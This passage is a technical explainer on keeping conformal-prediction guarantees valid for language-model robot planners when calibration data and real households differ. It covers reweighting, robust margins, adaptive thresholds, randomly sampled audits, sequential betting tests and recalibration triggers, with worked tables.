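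Giving the avocado tasks more weight would not help, because the avocado belongs on the blue plate in all of them. Knowing the second factor would not help either, because the first person never wants avocado on the green plate. The denominator is therefore zero, and there is no old task to weight more heavily. If the old tasks came from many people with different tastes, some would have the right label, but estimating their weights would require labelled tasks from the new user.

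### Allowing for the worst shift within a set distance

Robust conformal prediction chooses a threshold that works for every distribution within a set distance of the calibration distribution, regardless of which part of the scenario changes. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* names this as a way to relax S-ATLAS's assumption that calibration and test scenarios come from the same distribution. It suggests measuring the distance with an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation.

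Total variation gives the simplest version. A shift of size r can lower coverage by at most r, so the operator calibrates with an error level of ε − r and uses the score in position:

k = ⌈(N+1)(1 − ε + r)⌉

For an 85% target and 400 tasks, this gives:

| Allowed shift r | Coverage target in calibration | Score used | Minimum number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 341st | 6 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 361st | 9 |
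| 0.10 | 95% | 381st | 19 |
| 0.14 | 99% | 397th | 99 |
| 0.15 | 100% | None, so the set includes every action | No number is enough |

The last row follows from the worst case, in which a shift of 0.15 turns 15% of tasks into ones where the planner gives the correct action almost no confidence. Only a set containing every action would cover those tasks. The robot has to ask about every task once the allowed shift reaches 0.05 for a 95% target, or 0.015 for a 98.5% target.

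This approach can handle a small intent shift. Suppose the food-sorting robot gets a user who disagrees with the first person only about avocado, while the foods on the table stay the same. Avocado appears on 10.7% of tables, so the distance is at most 0.107. Calibrating for 85.7% would preserve the 75% target for this user, even if nobody knew that the disagreement was about avocado.

For larger shifts, the worst case is usually too pessimistic. The home with 90% ambiguous requests is at a distance of 0.4 from the calibration mix. Robust calibration for that distance would make the robot ask every time, while reweighting reaches 85% with a usable threshold.

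Someone also has to choose r, which can't be estimated from the old tasks. The manufacturer would probably choose it, and has an incentive to pick a small value because the robot then asks fewer questions. The best evidence would be labelled tasks from pilot homes outside the calibration set. The manufacturer could measure how far coverage falls in each home and set r near the largest drop.

Measuring coverage in one home with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 320 labelled tasks. Twenty pilot homes would need 6,400 labels, which would take 24 hours at KnowNo's single-step speed. But a manufacturer with that much data could calibrate across homes with the two-ranking method of Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, which needs no distance. A customer should be sceptical of an r given without any labelled evidence.

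### Fixed weights for similar or recent tasks

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* offers a method for operators who know roughly which old tasks resemble the new ones, but not the exact ratios. The operator gives each old task a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, without looking at its score. The new task has a weight of 1. The shares and q̂ then follow as in the reweighting method, and coverage is at least:

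1 − ε − Σ (share of task i) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance introduced earlier for swapping old task i with the new one. If the tasks are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of old task i and the new task.

Suppose 100 of the 400 old tasks come from homes much like the new one (t = 0.02) and 300 from quite different homes (t = 0.20). With an 85% target, the operator's choice of weights has the following effect:

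| Weight for similar homes | Weight for different homes | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57% | 400 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 74% | 164 |
| 1 | 0 | 81% | 100 |

Lowering the weights on old tasks improves the guarantee but leaves less data for setting the threshold. If every old task had a weight of 0, the shift would not weaken the guarantee, but every prediction set would include every action. To avoid this, the weights have to add up to at least (1 − ε)/ε, which is 5.7 for an 85% target and 19 for a 95% target.

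The bound holds for any kind of shift, including intent shift. If there is no shift, every dᵢ is zero and the full coverage target holds for any fixed weights the operator chose. But a bad estimate of covariate-shift weights can reduce coverage even in a home just like the old ones.

Assuming so little weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator decided in advance to collect 200 clear and 200 ambiguous tasks. For the home with mostly ambiguous requests, weights of 1 for ambiguous tasks and 1/9 for clear ones give the same q̂ as before. But the bound now guarantees only 58% coverage, because it must hold even if the clear tasks provide no useful information about the new home.

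For gradual change, the weights can favour recent tasks, for example with a weight of 0.99^m for a task from m requests ago. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each request, coverage falls by at most 2 points. After a sudden change, such as a new kitchen, coverage could fall by up to 37 points after 100 further labelled tasks and up to 5 points after 300. This weighting therefore doesn't help a household that has stopped labelling.

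The researchers tested these recency weights on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90% target, the weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and widened the prediction intervals by 7%. When the researchers shuffled the readings to remove the drift, the weights widened the intervals by only 2%.

One election forecast weighted counties by similarity, using demographic data from four years earlier. The weights fell as counties became less similar, at a rate chosen to give an effective sample size of 100. A robot operator could weight homes in the same way, using the number of drawers, cupboards and residents in each.

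### Weights from the prompts themselves

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapted reweighting to text. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each old and new prompt into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, using a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the old embeddings from the new ones, and turn its probabilities into weights.
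3. Replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight of any old prompt, so that one unusual prompt can't force every option into the set.
4. Compute a single threshold for all the new prompts.

They tested 16 language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for a total of 272 subject pairs. Each question had six options, the target coverage was 90%, and the nonconformity score was KnowNo's. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage fell well below 90% in some pairs, and several models' coverage was below 90% in more than half. The correction raised median coverage for all 16 models and helped most where coverage had been lowest, though it also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

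The method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage, because its bound subtracts a weighted sum of distances, much like the bound for fixed weights. It automatically becomes more conservative when few old prompts resemble the new ones. At an 85% target, the prediction set always includes every option if the effective sample size is below about 6, and never does if it is 33 or more.

This test uses lettered options, much like KnowNo, and a robot could use its logged prompts without asking the user anything. But an exam question has the same answer whoever asks it, so the test doesn't cover phrases like "the usual mug", whose meaning depends on the user. Embeddings may also miss details that matter to a robot. A prompt that lists two drawers is nearly identical as text to one that lists a single drawer, but it makes "the drawer" ambiguous.

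*CoFact* uses a related approach to check language models' factual claims, and keeps updating the weights as the inputs change. It was designed for text, not for choosing a robot's actions.

### Letting the model label new inputs

Another option is to calibrate on the new home's requests, using labels generated by the planner, called pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) studied this for image classifiers in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. In the simplest version, the classifier's top choice counts as correct. Coverage is then at least 1 − ε − L, where L is a measure of loss on the new data that is at least as large as the classifier's error rate. This bound matches the earlier one for model-written labels.

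They improved on this by replacing the classifier's first choice with a random label whenever the classifier is too uncertain. Random labels usually have high scores, which enlarges the prediction sets. They set the cut-off for "too uncertain" so that the method reaches its target coverage on old labelled data.

The table shows coverage, with a target of 80%, and the average number of classes in the prediction set. The test images had altered appearance and added noise. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

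| Test images | Old threshold | First choice as label | Partly random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, strong noise | 24%, 0.4 | 33%, 0.8 | 53%, 2.3 | 80%, 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, medium noise | 52%, 0.9 | 49%, 0.8 | 91%, 3.8 | 80%, 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 30%, 0.8 | 29%, 0.8 | 78%, 4.8 | 80%, 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, mild noise | 75%, 4.5 | 42%, 0.8 | 93%, 15.2 | 80%, 5.8 |

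Using the model's first choice as the label was worse than leaving the threshold unchanged on all the photographs. Partly random labels were much better, but the prediction sets were still more than twice as large as necessary on CIFAR-100, and coverage was 27 points too low on the digits. Without true labels, an operator couldn't tell which error had occurred.

For household requests, random labels help only when the planner is uncertain, so they don't help when it confidently misjudges what the user wants. The method's assumptions also suit changes in camera images better than changes in users, because it was designed for cases where things look different but each class stays as common as before.

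### Generating tasks for the new environment

An operator can generate new data that resembles the new setting instead of adjusting old data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Environments Shift* for a robot that moves among other agents, such as a car among pedestrians. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment has changed.

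1. Train a generative model on recorded movements, together with the traffic density at the time.
2. During use, measure the current density and generate artificial movements for it.
3. Calibrate on the generated movements, scoring each by the largest error in the robot's predictions across all agents and times.
4. Increase the resulting q̂ to allow for differences between generated and real movements, using robust conformal prediction.
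5. Plan a path that stays outside the predicted regions.

In simulation, the method met its safety target under several kinds of shift, while an earlier conformal planner without the correction had more safety violations. The method needed the extra margin in step 4 even when the generated data were close to the real data.

Of these corrections, only this one has been tested on robot planning, although in simulation and without a language model. In a fairly simple household version, the operator could list the new kitchen's drawers and objects, have a program generate 400 requests about them, and label the requests in an hour and a half. This would correct for unfamiliar objects and layouts without interrupting the family. But the program would invent the goals, so the requests still wouldn't reflect what the family means by its words or what it prefers. Only the robust margin would allow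 for those differences, and someone would again have to choose its size.

### What the corrections cost in questions

None of these studies measured how often a household robot would ask for help, but we can make a rough comparison using the home where 90% of requests are ambiguous. At the old threshold, the robot in that home asks in about 81% of tasks. The table assumes, as before, that each extra percentage point of coverage adds one question per hundred tasks, until the robot asks every time.

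| Correction, with an 85% target | Coverage in this home | Extra questions per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0 |
| Correct covariate-shift weights | 85% | 10 |
| Worst case, r = 0.05 | 82–84% | 7–9 |
| Worst case, r = 0.10 | 91–93% | 16–18 |
| Worst case, r = 0.15 or more | 100% | 19, because it always asks |

Allowing for a shift of 0.05 isn't quite enough here. Allowing for 0.10 happens to be enough, but costs more questions than reweighting.

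In a home just like the old ones, correct weights would add no questions, while the worst-case method would still add about 5 per hundred tasks with r = 0.05 and 10 with r = 0.10. At ten tasks a day, r = 0.05 would add 50 questions every 100 days. The family could spend no more time answering 50 questions once to calibrate the robot on their own tasks, and their answers would also show what they mean.

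## Updating and auditing the threshold during use

Corrections computed before deployment leave the threshold fixed once the robot starts work. During use, however, the robot also learns the outcomes of some of its tasks and can use them to adjust the threshold. These adjustments can respond to any kind of shift, including intent shift, provided that the robot gets labels for tasks it did without asking for help as well as for those it asked about.

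### Adjusting the error level after each task

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that changes the error level after each task. Let α(t) be the error level the robot uses for task t. Let err(t) be 1 if the prediction set missed the correct action and 0 otherwise. Then:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(ε − err(t))

ε is still the failure rate the user accepts, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each success raises the level by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.045. Nine successes offset one miss, so the level settles only if one task in ten fails.

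The table shows six tasks with 400 calibration scenarios. The outcomes are invented and include three misses in a row, as might happen when someone new starts giving instructions.

| Task | Error level | Score that sets the threshold | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 361st | Success | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 359th | Success | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 357th | Miss | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 375th | Miss | 0.020 |
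| 5 | 0.020 | 393rd | Miss | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | None, so the set includes every action | Success | −0.020 |

From task 6, the robot asks about everything. It acts alone again no earlier than task 12, when the level is back above zero.

### A long-run average, not the next task

The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping.

1. Below a level of 0, the set includes every action, so no miss can occur and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so every task is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
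2. After T tasks, the level has changed by γ × (Tε − number of misses).
3. Therefore the miss rate minus ε equals (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (Tγ).

The gap between the miss rate and ε is then at most:

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

This bound holds for any sequence of tasks, even one designed to defeat the robot. But with γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound after 200 labelled tasks is still 0.95/10, or 9.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 1,900 labelled tasks.

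Line 3 also shows that the miss rate can fall further below 10% than it can rise above it. The level can't fall below −0.05, so the miss rate over those 200 tasks can exceed 10% by at most 1.5 points. The 9.5-point limit applies when the robot fails too rarely. The user is therefore fairly well protected against excess failures, but may have to answer many questions.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. At that step size, the bound after 200 tasks is 90.5 points, which is almost uninformative. A larger step reacts faster but can make the robot swing between acting on nearly everything and asking about nearly everything. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size.

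Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. With a fixed error level, coverage stayed well away from 90% for long periods, for example for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than would be expected by chance. They show results for only four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

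Updating and auditing the threshold does not guarantee success on the next task. A robot could ask for help with nine easy requests out of every ten, get the tenth wrong every time, and still meet a long-run success target of 90%.

### Labels that arrive only when the robot asks

The rule needs err(t) for every task. A household robot gets a label when it asks, but if its prediction set contains a single action, it acts and may never find out whether the action was right.

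Suppose the robot does 100 tasks in each of two homes, with an 85% target and a confidence threshold of 0.20. In each home it asks for help with 20 tasks, and the user finds the correct action in the set every time. The scores of these actions are evenly spaced from 0.50 to 0.69. The robot does the other 80 tasks without asking. In these tasks, the correct action's score is 0.10 when the robot is right and 0.95 when it is wrong.

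| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without asking, right | 60 | 80 |
| Acted without asking, wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Asked | 20 | 20 |
| Coverage at the old threshold | 80% | 100% |
| New threshold from the answered tasks | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New threshold from all 100 tasks | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The answered tasks are identical in the two homes, so no calculation based on them alone can give the right threshold for both. In Home A, the threshold should fall to 0.05 but rises to 0.33, which lowers coverage to 78%. In Home B, the robot is more cautious than necessary.

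Repeatedly recalculating the threshold from users' picks can make matters worse. Any action a user picks from the prediction set has at least the threshold confidence, so if there are enough picks to compute a new threshold, it can't be lower than the old one. Each round may raise it further. Answers of "none of these" can lower it, but they come only from tasks where the robot asked the user.

Adaptive conformal inference has the same problem if it skips unanswered tasks. In Home A it would record 20 successes in a row. With γ = 0.05, those successes would raise the error level from 0.15 to 0.30, even though the robot was failing one task in five.

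User complaints help only a little. If the user in Home A notices and reports half of the wrong actions, and the software counts every unreported action as a success, the failure rate appears to be 10%, well within the target.

This problem also occurs outside robotics. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) studied systems that send uncertain cases to people, using tweets in which one class made up only 3.21% of the training data. Every strategy tested sent tweets from that class disproportionately often, so the people saw an unrepresentative sample.

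*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents a method for cases where the user can give the correct answer only if the prediction set contains it. For example, the user of a search tool can confirm a document only if it appears in the results. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles this kind of feedback when the data aren't independent draws from one distribution. Both methods require someone to look at every prediction set, and no one does so when a robot acts without asking.

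Weighting can correct the bias if every task has some chance of receiving a label. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) gives an example of a perfectly calibrated model that appears miscalibrated when the chance of a label depends on the outcome. Weighting the cases by that chance recovers the correct result. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some cases often have no chance of a label. If a robot never asks for help when it is sure, the tasks it is sure about have no chance of a label either.

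The remedy is to ask about a random share of the tasks where the robot would have acted alone. If the robot in Home A asks about one in five of its 80 such tasks, it will find that it would have been right on about 12 and wrong on about 4. Counting each of these answers five times and each ordinary answer once reproduces the full 100 tasks and gives the correct threshold of 0.05.

### Feedback that arrives some of the time

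Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, built this weighting into the update. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, adjusts the score cut-off q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ / p(t)) × (err(t) − ε) × obs(t)

Here obs(t) is 1 if a label arrives and 0 otherwise, and p(t) is the probability that a label arrives, given the robot's input. The cut-off changes only when a label arrives. If labels arrive one time in five, each one moves the cut-off five times as far as it would if labels always arrived.

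The method assumes that, for a given input, whether a label arrives doesn't depend on whether the robot was wrong. This holds when the robot asks questions at random times, but not when labels come from people complaining about mistakes. The software must also know p(t), p(t) must be above zero, and the person must answer every question.

Zhao and colleagues state their bound for the actual miss rate, but it can hold only on average, because there is always a small chance that no label arrives for a very long time. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states the guarantee for a related method as an average over the possible patterns of label arrival.

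Rare labels also make the updates abrupt. Zhao and colleagues also derive a version for adaptive conformal inference. With γ = 0.05, ε = 0.10 and labels for a fifth of the tasks where the robot acts alone, a single labelled miss lowers the error level by 0.225. If the level fell from 0.10 to −0.125, the robot would ask about roughly the next 25 tasks.

The first test of the method used Amazon share prices, with a 90% target and labels available only 10% of the time. The table shows results for a simple forecasting model.

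| Step-size setting | Coverage, not divided by p | Coverage, divided by p | Interval width, not divided | Interval width, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 87.6% | 9 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 17 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 93.7% | 47 | 425 |

When p is constant, dividing by it has the same effect as using a step ten times larger, so the numbers repeat from row to row. The division matters more for a robot, whose chance of getting a label changes from task to task. With another forecasting model, coverage averaged 90.2%, but the longest run of consecutive misses was about 29, which is probably too unreliable for household use.

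In the robot version, ConformalDAgger, the robot asks an expert for help when the calibrated interval around its next movement becomes too wide. After each round of tasks, the researchers retrain the robot on the expert's corrections. In simulation, the robot carried a cup to the expert's preferred place, and the expert stepped in at random 20% of the time. When the expert began to prefer a different place, a form of intent shift, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20% to 60%. That share stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asks for help when several trained copies of its policy disagree. The miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20% with ConformalDAgger, compared with 100% and 40% for EnsembleDAgger.

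ConformalDAgger was also tested on a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The robot learned from 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, then the expert switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help after the switch, and once retrained it made a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger. In this test the software prompted the expert at random 20% of the time, so the assumption about labels held by design.

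The experiments show that randomly timed labels can reveal a change in what a person wants, but not how well this works with language, where a household gives perhaps ten requests a day rather than many corrections within one task.

### Later work with language models

As of December 2026, no published language-model planner appears to adjust its threshold using the household tasks it performs. CoFineLLM, by Wang and colleagues, still computes the threshold before the robot starts work.

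The closest robot system is R2-VLA, from Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The robot follows language instructions and asks an expert for the next movement when it is uncertain. Its software stores the expert's corrections in a memory from which it retrieves examples later. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger memory changes both the robot's actions and its uncertainty, so the old threshold may no longer be valid. After each memory update, they therefore do the following:

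1. Draw a fresh set of calibration tasks.
2. Run all of them with each candidate threshold and count the failures.
3. Keep the thresholds whose failure counts are low enough to pass a statistical test, with an allowance for testing many candidates.
4. Choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

The corrections never serve as calibration data, which avoids the bias from answered requests. If the designers fix the number of updates in advance and divide δ among the calibrations, the guarantee holds across all of them with probability 1 − δ. In simulation, the robot reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type. On average, it asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points, depending on the model. As the memory grew, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. A family would not tolerate a robot repeating the same scene with every candidate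 threshold, as it can in a simulator.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, studied the hardest case, in which the system never sees the result of its own predictions. For each input, the system either outputs a prediction set or asks for the label, choosing at random when to ask. Over T tasks, it asks for labels on an expected fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which for 8,000 tasks is 5%, or 400 labels.

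The method was tested on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model by safety risk. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, its prediction sets were only somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which saw every label, at similar coverage. But the guarantee is weak for a single home. With six candidate thresholds, it still allows expected coverage to fall short by up to 18 percentage points after 8,000 tasks, which would take more than two years at ten tasks a day. The proof also assumes that the robot's behavior doesn't affect later tasks, but people often rephrase their requests after a mistake.

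### Auditing a random share of tasks

An audit checks the threshold without changing it. The software selects tasks at random, for example one in five, as it does when collecting a home's first calibration set. In each selected task, the robot asks what the user wants before it acts or reveals its choice, and the software records a miss if the prediction set doesn't contain the correct action.

Asking the user before the robot acts prevents damage, and the user may answer more honestly than after seeing what the robot chose. If users often ignore the question when they are in a hurry, the audited tasks are no longer a random sample, so the operator should track how often users answer.

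The number of audited tasks depends on the fall in coverage that the operator wants to detect. For a fall from 85% to 75%, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power requires about:

[1.645 × √(0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75)]² / 0.10² ≈ 90 tasks

The operator would raise an alarm at 20 or more misses out of 90. At 85% coverage, 13 or 14 misses are typical, compared with 22 or 23 at 75%. The actual power is slightly below 80% because misses come in whole numbers.

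| Coverage falls from 85% to | Audited tasks needed | Time at two audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 340 | 170 days |
| 75% | 90 | 45 days |
| 70% | 42 | 21 days |
| 65% | 25 | 13 days |

At ten tasks a day, a robot whose coverage has fallen to 75% makes about 45 extra mistakes in those 45 days. An audit in one home therefore catches large failures reasonably soon but not small ones.

As with calibration at home, the only extra burden comes from questions the planner would not otherwise have asked. At the help rate of KnowNo's kitchen robot, about 30 of the 90 questions would be extra.

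A manufacturer can also combine audits across homes. A thousand homes with two audits a day each supply 90 results in about an hour, fast enough to catch a faulty model update on the day of its release. But the combined figure would hide a change in what one family means by its requests.

### Testing after every answer

The 90-task test is valid for only one check of the result. If the operator repeats it after every new answer, the chance of a false alarm soon exceeds 5%. Sequential tests of exchangeability avoid this problem, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe using them to detect distribution shift in a deployed system.

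For each audited task, the software computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one. If the tasks are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the new tasks are harder, p tends to be small. The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each task by a factor such as 1.5 − p. With this factor, a p-value of 0.1 raises the capital by 40%, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%.

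Under exchangeability the bets are fair, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. The operator can therefore check the capital after every answer. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses this kind of test to decide when a model needs retraining. The bets may depend on earlier p-values but not on the full data, because a test based on the full data could never accumulate evidence (*Betting on Moments*, 2026).

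In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly such betting tests detect a change in the correct answers for the same inputs, which corresponds to intent shift. On three datasets, the average delay was about 115 to 190 labelled cases. A test that tracked the miss rate, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 475 to 813 cases. The betting test was probably faster partly because it uses the scores, not just whether each prediction set missed. At two audits a day, it would still take two to three months to detect the change.

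The test responds to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. On data about medical spending, it raised an alarm after a shift that had increased coverage. Prinster and colleagues avoided this by reweighting the calibration data as the inputs changed. Their version raised an alarm only if the reweighting failed or the correct answers had changed.

### What tests can detect without labels

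A betting test can also run on the robot's inputs alone, using how unusual each scene and instruction is as the score, so it needs no answers from the user. Prinster and colleagues run it alongside the test with labels. If only the test with labels raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in the correct answers.

The planner's choices can also help reveal changes during use. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had small language models choose from lists of options and compared how often each option ranked first with its usual frequency. Over windows of 50 decisions, this comparison detected 95–99% of changes in how often each option was the correct answer. Detectors based on confidence or on the text of the inputs missed these changes. The equivalent for a robot would be to track how often the planner chooses each drawer or bin.

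| Change | Inputs alone | Planner's outputs | Audited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects or more ambiguous requests | Yes | Often | Yes, if the scores change |
| New version of the language model | No | Yes, by rerunning stored prompts | Yes, if the scores change |
| Same words, different meaning | No | No | Yes |

A pure intent shift does not show up in the robot's logs, so even a better detector cannot find it from those logs alone, and someone has to ask the user.

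### When to recalibrate

An operator should write down the triggers for recalibration before the robot goes into use. The numbers below are reasonable starting points for an 85% target.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Change to the model, prompt, object detector or retrieval memory | Recalibrate before the new version goes live |
| New person giving instructions, new home or reorganised kitchen | Collect a new local set |
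| 20 or more misses in a planned batch of 90 audits | Ask about every task while collecting a new set |
| Betting capital of 100 on audited tasks | Check whether misses have risen, and if so, ask about every task while collecting a new set |
| Average adaptive error level below half of ε over 100 labelled tasks | Collect a new set, because the old scores no longer fit |
| Alarm from the inputs or planner's choices, or a sudden change in the help rate | Audit every second task until the misses confirm or rule out a problem |

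An alarm based only on inputs or choices shouldn't trigger recalibration by itself, because many new objects and phrases are harmless. Extra audits take less work than building a new calibration set. If a new set is needed, it can include the audit results, weighted by the audit rate at the time of each audit.

The new set should contain only tasks from after the alarm. The tasks that caused the alarm include unusually many misses, partly by chance, so using them would tend to make the robot too cautious. At ten requests a day, asking about every task supplies 50 new labels in five days. Once the new threshold is in place, the operator resets the audit count to zero and the betting capital to 1.
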